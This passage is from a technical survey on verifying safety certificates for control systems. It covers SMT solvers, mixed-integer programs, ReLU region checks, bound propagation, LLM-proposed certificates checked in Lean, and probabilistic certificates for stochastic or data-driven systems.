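*SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers* determine whether any numbers satisfy a given combination of equations and inequalities. Peruffo and colleagues used two, Z3 and dReal. Z3 handles polynomials exactly. dReal also accepts sines, exponentials and tanh, but needs a bounded domain. It computes the range of each expression over a box of states, discards the parts of the box where these ranges rule out a violation, splits the rest and repeats.

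If nothing is left, dReal returns "unsat", which proves there is no violation. Otherwise it returns "δ-sat", which means only that some state satisfies the query when every comparison may be off by a small tolerance δ.

Suppose the Lie derivative is −0.0005 everywhere and δ is 0.001. The decrease condition holds, but dReal may return δ-sat because the weakened query is also satisfied by states where |B| ≤ 0.001 and the Lie derivative is at least −0.001. Multiplying B by 10 changes the Lie derivative to −0.005, so no state satisfies the weakened query at the same δ. A smaller δ would also help, but the search would take longer.

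A δ-sat answer therefore neither confirms nor refutes a certificate. Some tools still accept a certificate after a δ-sat answer, or leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) rechecked, without such relaxations, safety or stability certificates that existing tools had accepted for 19 systems. The certificates for only 11 systems passed. Those for four more ended in δ-sat, so they may still be valid, and those for the remaining four failed a stricter sum-of-squares check.

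The main drawback of SMT solvers is that their running time grows quickly with network size. On a two-variable system, Zhang and colleagues found that dReal took 0.36 seconds for a network with 20 neurons and 1.27 seconds for one with 32, but more than three hours for one with 64. Z3 had not finished after three hours with 20 neurons in one layer, though it finished in 16 seconds with two layers of ten.

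### Mixed-integer programs

Networks built from the activation max(0, z), known as *ReLU*, allow a different approach. If z lies between −2 and 3, then y = max(0, z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3a, y ≤ z + 2(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number unknowns is a *mixed-integer program*. For a discrete-time system with linear dynamics, the verifier can maximise B at the next state subject to B ≤ 0 at the current one. If the maximum is at most zero, no step leaves the region B ≤ 0.

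The solver tries values for the whole-number unknowns and uses linear programs to rule out many combinations at once. With 100 undecided neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that both this method and SMT solvers scale poorly with network size.

As it runs, the solver tracks the highest value found so far and an upper bound on the true maximum. Only the upper bound can prove that the condition holds on every state. If the solver stops early with a highest value of −0.3 and an upper bound of 0.2, the check is inconclusive because the true maximum could still be positive. Nonlinear dynamics must first be enclosed between linear bounds, and slack in those bounds can cause an apparent violation.

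### ReLU networks, region by region

A ReLU network divides the state space into regions, in each of which the same neurons are active. Within a region B is linear, so its gradient is constant. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method uses this to check a ReLU barrier function exactly:

1. Divide the domain into boxes and discard those where bounds on B exclude zero.
2. In the remaining boxes, list the possible patterns of active neurons, and use linear programs to keep those that occur somewhere on the surface B = 0.
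3. Check the decrease condition within each of these regions, and again wherever regions meet.

The places where regions meet need their own check because the gradient jumps there. Zhang and colleagues give the example

x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u. With the signs used here, the candidate is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which a network with four neurons can represent. The region B ≤ 0 is a diamond. On each of its four sides, away from the corners, some input stops B from rising. But at the top corner, (0, 1), x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input, and |x₁| cannot fall below zero, so B must rise. Just to the right of the corner, u has to be about −5 or lower to stop B from rising, while just to the left it has to be about 5 or higher. A verifier that checks only the four sides would accept this false certificate.

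At such a point, the correct test requires at least one adjacent region to have an input that keeps the motion in that region without increasing B there. At (0, 1), moving into the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, but preventing B from increasing there requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand region has the same conflict with the signs reversed, so the point correctly fails the test. With this extra test, a certificate can use ReLU even though ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

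The 2023 method took 108 seconds to check a network with one layer of 1,024 neurons in two variables. It took 3.3 hours for a network with two layers of 64 neurons in three variables. For a six-variable model of one spacecraft approaching another, it took 3.9 hours to check a network with three layers of 32 neurons, which involved 207,405 regions.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduced these times considerably. It finds a first region on a line between a safe state and an unsafe one, because B must be zero somewhere on that line. It then follows the surface B = 0 from region to region by switching one neuron at a time. In each region it tries a quick sufficient test first and solves the full nonlinear problem only if that test is inconclusive.

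SEEV also adds a training penalty that makes nearby states on the surface more likely to activate the same neurons, which leaves fewer regions to check. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, the penalty cut the number of regions from more than 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the certified region.

The table compares the two methods on the same networks:

| System | Variables | Hidden layers | 2023 method | SEEV |
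|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 of 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 of 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 2 of 8 | 179 s | 9.8 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 of 8 | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| hi-ord₈ | 8 | 4 of 16 | Over 3 hours | 22.4 s |

The networks in higher dimensions are still small. SEEV's soundness proof also assumes that dReal solves the remaining nonlinear problems. An ordinary optimiser used instead can stop at a local optimum and miss a violation elsewhere.

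### Covering the domain with cells

Another approach works for any certificate with a known limit on how quickly its conditions can change. Let c(x) be a quantity that must be at most zero everywhere, such as the Lie derivative in the whole-domain version. Suppose c changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and the verifier divides the domain into cells and finds that c is at most −0.1 at every centre. Within 0.01 of a centre, c can rise by at most 0.1, so it stays at or below zero. Cells with a half-width of 0.01 are therefore small enough. (A strict condition needs a margin slightly above 0.1.)

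Each cell is 0.02 wide, so the box [−1, 1]ⁿ needs 100 cells along each axis, or 100ⁿ in total. That is 10⁴ cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. At a million evaluations per second, the check takes 0.01 seconds for two variables and almost 12 days for six.

This calculation measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate. With straight-line distance, the corner of a cell is √n times as far from the centre as the middle of a side, so the cells must be narrower by that factor. With six variables, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ cells, which would take nearly seven years to check.

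The limit of 10 must be proved, because an estimate from samples could miss a steep slope between them, just as the original samples could miss a violation.

Using cells of uniform size wastes most of this effort, because a half-width of 0.5 is enough where c is −5. *Branch and bound* therefore starts with large cells, computes an upper bound on c in each, accepts the cells where this bound is at most zero, and splits the others. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies this to barrier functions by bounding the network and its gradient over boxes. In *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang describes how to draw new training data from the undecided cells and tests the method on a pendulum and a navigation task.

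The 2023 paper lets the user approximate the dynamics with Taylor models, which come with an error bound, or by sampling. Sampling alone does not guarantee an error bound, so a check that relies on it is not a proof.

### Propagating linear bounds

Tighter bounds reduce how often the cells have to be split. Vertovec and colleagues use linear functions of the state as bounds, rather than fixed numbers. For each neuron, they enclose the activation function between two straight lines over the range of inputs that can occur in the cell. They combine these lines layer by layer into bounds on B, and do the same for its gradient. They enclose the dynamics using a Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error bound.

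The Lie derivative multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, so the method also needs linear bounds on products, for which it uses *McCormick bounds*. For example, if 0.4 ≤ p ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.1, then p − 0.4 and v are both nonnegative, so (p − 0.4)v ≥ 0, which gives pv ≥ 0.4v. Similarly, (0.5 − p)v ≥ 0 gives pv ≤ 0.5v.

Suppose the verifier has to show that pv − 0.6v is at most zero in this box. With fixed ranges, pv is at most 0.05 and 0.6v is at least 0, so the verifier can only show that the difference is at most 0.05, and it would have to split the box. The linear bound gives pv − 0.6v ≤ −0.1v, which is never positive in this box, so the verifier can accept the whole box.

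Vertovec and colleagues use triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts as cells and split each undecided cell along its longest edge. If the method proves from the linear bounds that a condition fails, it returns a counterexample. It can check many cells in parallel on a graphics card.

For two networks with two layers of 64 tanh neurons, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The slowest check, presumably for the four-variable cart-pole system, took 36 minutes and processed about three million cells, although the network had only two layers of 64 neurons. The method split cells mostly where B or the decrease condition was close to zero, so training with larger margins should make verification faster.

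### Systems in which more always leads to more

Some systems have a structure that lets them be checked using large cells, even in thousands of dimensions. A discrete-time system is *monotone* if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In some traffic models, for example, extra cars on one road never reduce the number of cars on another. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* combines this property with certificates that never decrease when a state variable increases.

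Suppose a system has two variables, x and y, whose next values are both 0.45(x + y), and let B = max(x, y) − 0.5. In the cell where x and y lie between 0 and 0.4, the highest corner, (0.4, 0.4), moves to (0.36, 0.36), where B = −0.14. Every other state in the cell moves to a state that is no higher in either variable, so B is at most −0.14 after the step. One evaluation therefore covers the entire cell without requiring a bound on the slope.

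The unsafe set must have a matching shape, so that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. "The density on some road exceeds 40" meets this condition, but an obstacle in the middle of a room doesn't.

The method trained and verified a controller and certificate for a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 787 seconds, using 13,666 samples. It took 542 seconds and 151,001 samples for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables. A method based on slope limits needed a million samples for a system with two variables and had not succeeded after 12 hours on a system with three.

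The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of variables if the number of cells stays fixed, which is not always possible. A two-variable traffic example needed 103,000 cells with a one-step lookahead. The 1,000-variable network used a lookahead of up to 50,000 steps, which reduces the need for small cells.

The stepped cart is not monotone, because a higher position leads to a lower velocity at the next step. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds may be too loose to prove safety. The method also assumes monotonicity, so if the real system is not monotone, passing the check does not prove it safe.

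### Choosing a verifier

| Certificate and system | Method | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomial, few variables | Z3 or another exact solver | Time grows very quickly with degree and number of variables |
| Short formula or small network with sines or tanh | dReal | Certificates with margins below the tolerance may stay undecided |
| ReLU network, linear dynamics in discrete time | Mixed-integer program | Number of undecided neurons |
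| ReLU network, continuous time | SEEV | Number of regions on the surface B = 0 |
| Network with hundreds of smooth neurons, up to about four variables | Linear bounds with splitting | Number of cells where a condition is nearly violated |
| Hundreds or thousands of variables, monotone dynamics | Monotone certificate | Shape of the unsafe set, and whether the system really is monotone |

Verification is much easier when the verifier does not have to handle a network's gradient. The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets involve only B itself, so it makes sense to check them first and reject bad candidates early.

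### Certificates proposed by language models

None of these checks depends on where B came from, so a language model can suggest a certificate without anyone having to trust the model. A sound verifier won't accept a wrong certificate, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. If the verifier accepts the certificate, the proof is as good as for one that an expert derived by hand. But the model must not be able to change the verification problem, for instance by shrinking the initial set or adding a convenient assumption.

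In LLM2Cert, a language model proposes an explicit formula for the certificate and, if necessary, a controller. LLM2Cert turns these into a list of statements to prove and sends each to an SMT solver or to Lean, a proof assistant. A second model writes the Lean proofs but cannot edit the statements. Lean's small core program checks every step, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the first model, which gets up to five attempts.

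One of Cao and colleagues' examples is the system

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀, x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). With the signs used here, the model proposed

B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

SMT solvers quickly proved that the inputs stay within their limits and that B has the right sign on the initial and unsafe sets. They could not settle the decrease condition: Z3 does not support cosine, dReal needs a bounded domain, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds.

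Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof. On the circle B = 0, the rate at which B falls is

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² and x₂² are each at most 1 and add up to 1. The first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂² respectively, so their sum is at least 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

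LLM2Cert solved 81 of the 105 problems in a benchmark that covers stability as well as safety. A single proposal without feedback was enough for 63. Cao and colleagues also ran the solvers and Lean separately on the 81 successful certificates. The solvers proved all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in less than two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 30 of the 41 polynomial certificates, averaging more than eight minutes each, and 34 of the other 40.

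The model also repaired more proofs when the feedback was more detailed. Of 26 proofs that had failed at the first attempt, it repaired 21 when given a structured description of the error, but only one when given just a notice of failure.

These certificates are short formulas rather than networks, which makes them easier to verify. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, also have a language model write formulas, in their case polynomials, after training it on problems with known answers. They produce these problems backwards. They choose a random polynomial B and construct dynamics for which it is a certificate:

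f = −∇B + S∇B,

where ∇B is the gradient and S is a matrix with Sᵀ = −S. The first part moves the state downhill on B. The second moves it along a level set of B, so it does not change the value. The Lie derivative is therefore −‖∇B‖², which is never positive. They then place the initial set around a minimum of B and the unsafe set around a high point on the edge of the domain.

For a new system, the model's guess fixes B, so the remaining sum-of-squares problem is convex even though λ(x) is still unknown. Ren and Zhao report that this approach is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods. The numerical solver's answer still needs one of the repairs described earlier before it counts as a proof.

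### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the program that runs it makes rounding errors. Graphics cards often compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00006 apart near 1,000. Rounding can therefore give the wrong sign to a bound computed as a small difference between two numbers of that size. The standard remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down at each step. Alternatively, the verifier can require a margin larger than the total rounding error, as in the repair of sum-of-squares solutions.

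Rounding also affects the controller. Most verifiers treat a network as an exact function of real numbers, but the deployed controller computes a rounded version of it, perhaps on different hardware. If the difference has a known bound, the verifier can treat the difference as a small disturbance.

Programming mistakes are harder to bound. Suppose an input u between −0.5 and 0.5 changes B at the rate wu, and the verifier's bounds on w in some cell are −1 and 0.5. A programmer might mistakenly use only w = −1 to calculate how fast the input can lower B, and get a rate of 0.5 for the whole cell. But w could be zero, and then the input has no effect on B. An error like this could make the verifier accept false certificates without warning.

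A cheap precaution is to run the verifier on certificates known to be false. Three examples from this and earlier sections test for different faults:

- B = x³ for the system x′ = 1 exposes a verifier that checks the unsound version of the decrease condition.
- The diamond |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 exposes a verifier that ignores jumps in the gradient.
- B = p² + v² − 0.5 for the cart with u = −0.9p − v has a violation so small that a coarse grid misses it.

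A verifier can pass these tests and still be incorrect. Agreement with a second verifier that shares no code with the first is better evidence. The strongest evidence is a proof that a small, well-tested program can check, so nobody has to trust the large program that found it.

Cao and colleagues partly achieve this. They proved in Lean that their certificate conditions imply safety or stability, which rules out the kind of mistake found in the 2004 theorem. But Lean checked only 43 of the 296 statements about the 81 successful certificates. SMT solvers settled the other 253, so the guarantee for those still depends on the solvers' code being correct.

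## Certificates when the dynamics are unknown or random

The verifiers in the previous section need a formula for the closed loop because they test the decrease condition at states where no one has observed the system. Sometimes no such formula is available, because the engineer has only recordings of the system or because the next state depends on random disturbances with no useful bound. In either case, methods often cannot guarantee that every trajectory is safe, so they make a weaker claim, which varies by method.

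### Testing the conditions at random states

Suppose an engineer can put a discrete-time system in any state x and observe the next state y, but has no formula for computing y from x. *A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification* (2024) points out that checking the transition condition requires exact knowledge of the dynamics. The *scenario approach* instead imposes the condition only at N randomly drawn states. With the convex condition B(y) ≤ γB(x), each observed pair (x, y) gives one linear inequality in the coefficients of B.

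Let d be the number of unknowns. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then, with confidence at least 1 − β, the resulting B violates the condition on at most a share ε of the states. The distribution that produced the samples also defines this share, and β limits the probability of drawing a misleading sample.

A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 200 × (13.82 + 15), or 5,764 samples after rounding up. Raising the confidence by lowering β to 10⁻¹² adds only about 2,760 samples, while halving ε doubles the total.

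The number of state variables affects the bound only through d, which also includes any multipliers that the solver chooses after seeing the samples. The bound applies to convex problems, so it doesn't cover a neural network whose weights are all free.

### Why a 1% share is not a 1% risk

Suppose a system's state lies between 0 and 100 and grows by 0.5 at each step. Runs start between 0 and 10, and states of 90 or more are unsafe. Let B be −1 below 50 and 1 from 50 upwards. B rises only in steps that start between 49.5 and 50, so the condition B(y) ≤ B(x), where y is the state after x, fails on 0.5% of the states. Yet every run passes through these states and ends up unsafe.

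*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) samples whole trajectories instead of states, so the guarantee applies to a new trajectory drawn from the same distribution. This is much closer to the risk an engineer cares about. However, the guarantee covers only the recorded length of time and provides little assurance for starting states that the distribution rarely produces.

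### Closing the gaps between samples

A limit on how quickly the condition can change turns a statement about most states into one about all of them. Scale the domain to a box with sides of length 1 and sample it uniformly. Let the condition be c(x) ≤ 0, let L be the most that c can change per unit of distance, and let n be the number of state variables. At the samples, impose the stricter condition

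c(x) ≤ −L·ε^(1/n).

If c were positive at some state, the stricter condition would fail at every state within ε^(1/n) of it in each coordinate. Those states make up more than a fraction ε of the box, even if the original state is at a corner. The scenario bound rules this out with confidence 1 − β, so c is at most zero everywhere with the same confidence. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses this correction.

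The number of samples now grows exponentially with n, as it did when the domain was covered with cells. With 15 unknowns and β = 10⁻⁶, keeping the correction at 0.01L requires about 576,000 samples for two state variables and about 58 trillion for six.

L is also hard to obtain for an unknown system. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) derives a formula for L for quadratic certificates, but the formula depends on the coefficients of B, and the solver needs L to choose them. Limiting the coefficients in advance removes this circular dependence. L can also be estimated from the steepest slope between sampled pairs, but *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this estimate as only a lower bound. Fitting an extreme-value distribution to the sampled slopes may give a better estimate,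 but still not a proven upper bound.

### Learning the dynamics from one recorded run

If the engineer knows which terms can appear in the dynamics, a few observations may determine their coefficients exactly. Wooding and colleagues write the next state as A·D(x), where D(x) is a *dictionary*, a list of functions such as x₁, x₁x₂ and sin x₁. Only the coefficient matrix A is unknown.

The stepped cart shows how this works. Suppose the engineer knows only that the next position and velocity are linear in p and v, and records

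(0.5, 0) → (0.5, −0.05) → (0.495, −0.095).

The first step shows that p contributes p to the next position and −0.1p to the next velocity. Subtracting this contribution from the second step leaves the effect of v, which is 0.1v on the next position and 0.9v on the next velocity. These two steps determine the whole model, so any of the earlier methods can be used to search for a certificate that holds at every state.

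In general, the recording needs at least as many steps as the dictionary has terms, and the dictionary's values at the visited states must be linearly independent. A recording of a cart resting at the centre gives no information about the dynamics, however long it is. The data must also be free of noise. If the last position above were recorded as 0.496 instead of 0.495, the coefficient 0.1 would come out as 0.08. Wooding and colleagues mention an extension to noisy data but don't carry it out. A missing term is just as harmful, but it can be detected by recording a few extra steps, which usually won't fit the recovered model if a term is missing.

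They use the recovered model to train k-inductive neural certificates, which may rise temporarily, and to verify them with Z3 or dReal:

| System | Dictionary terms | Recorded states | k | Hidden neurons | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Exponentials and squared sines | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

All three certificates fail the ordinary one-step conditions, so these functions prove safety only with lookahead.

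The polynomial example violates the earlier assumption that no step leaves the domain, which here is a square from −2 to 2 in each variable. Its initial set contains (1.5, −2), and the next state from there is (0.7, −2.5), outside the square. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee for the rest of that run, even though the solver found no counterexample.

### When the next state is random

Random disturbances often have no hard limit, or one so large that no certificate can cover the worst case. Prajna therefore bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. In discrete time, the conditions are:

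1. B ≥ 0 at every state.
2. B ≤ γ on the initial set.
3. B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set.
4. From every state, the expected value of B after one step is at most its current value.

The probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is then at most γ. To see why, suppose we freeze each run as soon as B reaches 1 or more. By condition 4, the average of B over all possible runs is still at most γ after T steps. Let q be the probability that a run has frozen by then. The frozen runs contribute at least q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so q ≤ γ. This is true for every T, so the bound holds over unlimited time.

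Condition 1 is essential because, without it, B could go from 0.1 to 1 with probability 0.9 and to −8 with probability 0.1. The average would stay at 0.1, but 90% of the runs would become unsafe.

In continuous time, a *stochastic differential equation* adds random noise to the vector field f. The expected rate of change of B is then its Lie derivative plus a noise term, which is ½σ²·∂²B/∂v² for noise of strength σ acting on the velocity v. Prajna requires this total to be at most zero and stops each run when it leaves the domain, so the bound does not cover what happens afterwards.

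The true probability may be far below γ. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that dynamic programming can compute it explicitly but usually requires a very large amount of computation, whereas a certificate gives only a bound.

### Bounds for a limited time

Suppose noise of strength σ = 0.01 acts on the cart with u = −p − v. The expected rate of change of B = p² + v² is then −2v² + σ², which is positive when the cart stands still. No other B gives a useful bound for unlimited time, because the noise is certain to push the cart off the track eventually.

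The remedy is to let B rise, on average, by at most c per unit of time. The average after time T is then at most γ + cT, and the same argument shows that the probability of reaching the unsafe set by time T is at most

γ + cT.

If the cart starts with p² + v² ≤ 0.02, then γ = 0.02 and c = σ² = 0.0001. For T = 1,000, the bound is 0.12. For T ≥ 9,800, the bound is at least 1, so it gives no information.

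A 12% risk is a gross overestimate. In the long run the cart's position has a standard deviation of only about 0.007, and the end of the track is at 1. A better certificate is B = W², with

W = (4/3)(p² + pv + v²).

W is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most 0.04 at the start, so γ = 0.0016. The expected rate of change of B is at most −2W² + 8σ²W, which never exceeds 8σ⁴, so c = 8 × 10⁻⁸. For the same cart and noise, the bound for T = 1,000 falls to 0.00168, or about 0.17%.

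Letting B depend on time can also tighten the bound. In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026), time-varying certificates proved higher safety probabilities than fixed ones on every benchmark. The fixed certificates generally needed a high degree to give useful bounds.

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the finite-time method to work on stochastic differential equations. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* and other works extended the method to discrete time, assuming that the system never leaves a given set.

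### When the probabilities are unknown too

The expected value in condition 4 depends on how likely each disturbance is. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that the engineer knows the dynamics and the range of possible disturbances but has only samples from their probability distribution.

They prove that the system can have a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, which the system cannot leave under any permitted disturbance. The theorem assumes continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and independent disturbances from a bounded range with no gaps. Their method first computes such a set, using sums of squares and no samples. It then looks for a second function that drives runs from other states into the set.

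The second function has to grow by a fixed factor at each step, and the solver imposes this at all relevant states for each sampled disturbance. By the scenario bound, each step then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the current state. If runs need at most K steps to reach the invariant set, they stay safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

For ε = 0.01 and K = 20, this is only 82%. Raising it to 99% requires ε ≈ 0.0005, which increases the number of samples from 5,764 to about 115,000 for 15 unknowns and β = 10⁻⁶.

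*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) explains that a guarantee holding separately for each fixed state doesn't directly extend to several steps of an actual run, because the later states are random. If the dynamics are also unknown, the guarantee is weaker still. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves, with a stated confidence, only that most states have a high probability of being safe at the next step.

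### Training controllers for random systems

If the probabilities are known, a neural controller and its certificate can again be trained together. In discrete time, verification requires the expected value of the certificate network, which has no general formula. In *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (2023), Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues divide the range of disturbances into cells, bound the certificate in each cell and combine the bounds. They check the decrease condition on a grid of states, with a margin that covers the states between grid points.

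*Training with Hard Constraints* covers systems governed by stochastic differential equations, where the controller must reach a goal without first entering the unsafe set. The certificate must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on the initial set and at least 20 on the unsafe set. It must also decrease in expectation until the system reaches the goal or the unsafe set. The controller then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

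As in set-based training, the loss uses bounds over whole cells, so a loss of zero is a proof. The noise term contains second derivatives, which rules out ReLU certificates, so the certificates use smooth sigmoid neurons. Joint training succeeded on all four test systems:

| System | Variables | Controller | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | 8 hidden neurons | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
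| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 16 hidden neurons | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system | 3 | Linear | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 64 hidden neurons | 167,411 | 22.8 hours |

Every simulated run succeeded, so the true probabilities are probably well above 95%. With a fixed controller, the method handled up to five variables, but it took 11 minutes for three variables, 71 minutes for four and 32 hours for five.

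For larger systems, the paper keeps all but the last layer of the certificate fixed, which leaves a linear program, so the scenario bound applies. With a million samples and ten variables, this took 94 seconds and gave a success probability of 99.9994%. The proof allows the conditions to fail on up to 0.013% of the states, but the success probability holds only if they are met on those states too. The sampling gave extra weight to the initial, goal and unsafe sets, so the 0.013% isn't a share of volume.

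### Which probabilistic condition to use

Cao and colleagues compared several conditions for proving that a discrete-time system reaches a target safely with probability at least p:

| Condition | Unknown functions | Convex | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs of safety and progress | 2 | Yes | Runs must have a positive chance of staying safe forever |
| One function that steadily falls in expectation | 1 | No | The user must supply a robust invariant set |
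| Discounted growth | 1 | If λ is fixed | The function must be bounded on the safe set |
| Two linked functions | 2 | Yes | One function must be bounded |

The discounted condition uses a function h that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. Elsewhere, h(x) is at most λ times the expected value of h at the next step, for some λ between 0 and 1. If runs stop when they reach the target or become unsafe, the expected value of λᵏh therefore stays at least p, where k is the number of steps taken. Runs that reach the target contribute at most 1 to this expected value, runs that become unsafe contribute at most 0, and the contribution of runs that do neither shrinks to zero. The probability of reaching the target is therefore at least p.

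This condition and the one with two linked functions succeeded on all four of Cao and colleagues' examples. On the first, a polynomial system with two variables, raising the degree from 8 to 10 to 16 increased the provable probability from 0.15 to 0.50 to 0.65. Separate proofs of safety and progress failed at all three levels.

They also tried neural certificates with two layers of four or eight neurons and at most ten rounds of counterexamples. These failed on the first two polynomial systems, where semidefinite programs had succeeded within seconds. On a third, linear system, semidefinite programs proved a probability of 0.8 in less than a second, while successful neural searches took 14 to 65 seconds. Only the neural method could handle the fourth system, whose dynamics contain a sine. For a polynomial system with few variables, it therefore makes sense to try the discounted condition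 with a fixed λ close to 1 and to raise the degree before training a network.

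## When no certificate is found, and what a found one guarantees

Every search described so far can end without a certificate. Edwards and colleagues write that a failed search proves nothing about the system, and Dai and colleagues make the same point about polynomial certificates. The system may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the search too limited, and a few tests usually show which is the case.

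### Finding out why a search failed

| Cause | Test | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The controller is unsafe | Look for a run from the initial set to the unsafe set | Change the controller, or search for it together with the certificate |
| No controller can be safe | Apply the most protective action from the worst starting states | Shrink the initial set or use a stronger motor |
| The template is too small | Impose the conditions at a few sampled states only | Add terms, raise the degree or combine several functions |
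| The condition is too strict | Keep the template and change the condition | Use the exponential form with several values of λ, or look several steps ahead |
| The solver failed numerically | Rescale the variables or try a second solver | Keep the better scaling, drop unneeded monomials and leave more slack |

It makes sense to look for an unsafe run first, because a single one proves that the system is unsafe and has no certificate. Random starting states can easily miss such a run, so an optimiser that repeatedly adjusts the starting state to bring the run closer to the unsafe set has a better chance of finding one.

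For a system with finitely many states, a failed search reveals an unsafe run. Prajna and Rantzer use the *dual* of their linear program, which has a solution exactly when no certificate exists. In their four-state example, a solution to the dual is a flow that carries one unit from the initial state 1 to the unsafe state 4, with nothing lost on the way. The only such flow follows the unsafe path 1→2→4.

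Sometimes no controller can keep the system safe. Suppose the cart's motor can push with a strength of at most 0.1. A cart that starts at the centre with a speed of 0.5 then needs 0.5²/(2 × 0.1) = 1.25 units of track to stop under full braking, but it has only 1. To handle every start in the initial disc, the motor needs a strength of more than about 0.134. With a weaker motor, the designer has to lower the permitted starting speed.

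If the controller seems safe, the next thing to check is the template. A certificate must meet its conditions at every state, and therefore at any small sample of states. When the controller is fixed and the condition is linear in B, imposing the condition at the sampled states gives a small linear program, which solvers handle reliably. If the linear program has no solution, the template contains no certificate for that condition.

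The cart with the weaker pull, u = −0.2p − v, shows how few states this can take. With the template B = ap² + qv² − c and the whole-domain condition, four states are enough:

- Starting at rest in the centre requires c ≥ 0.
- Starting in the centre with speed 0.5 requires c ≥ 0.25q.
- The unsafe state p = 1, v = 0 requires a > c.
- The decrease condition at p = 0.5, v = 0.005 requires a ≤ 0.21q.

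The first and third inequalities make a positive, so q is positive too. But a would then have to be both above 0.25q and at most 0.21q. Adding the pv term solves the problem, as before.

The usual remedy is to raise the polynomial's degree. In an example with random noise from *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, the provable probability of staying safe rose from 0.006 with degree 3 to 0.108 with degree 6 and 0.389 with degree 10.

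Raising the degree doesn't help if the condition is too strict for any polynomial to satisfy. For the cart in the wind, no polynomial of any degree satisfies the whole-domain version, but a quadratic satisfies the exponential form. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) automates the choice of λ and degree by trying every λ on a list with every degree in a given range.

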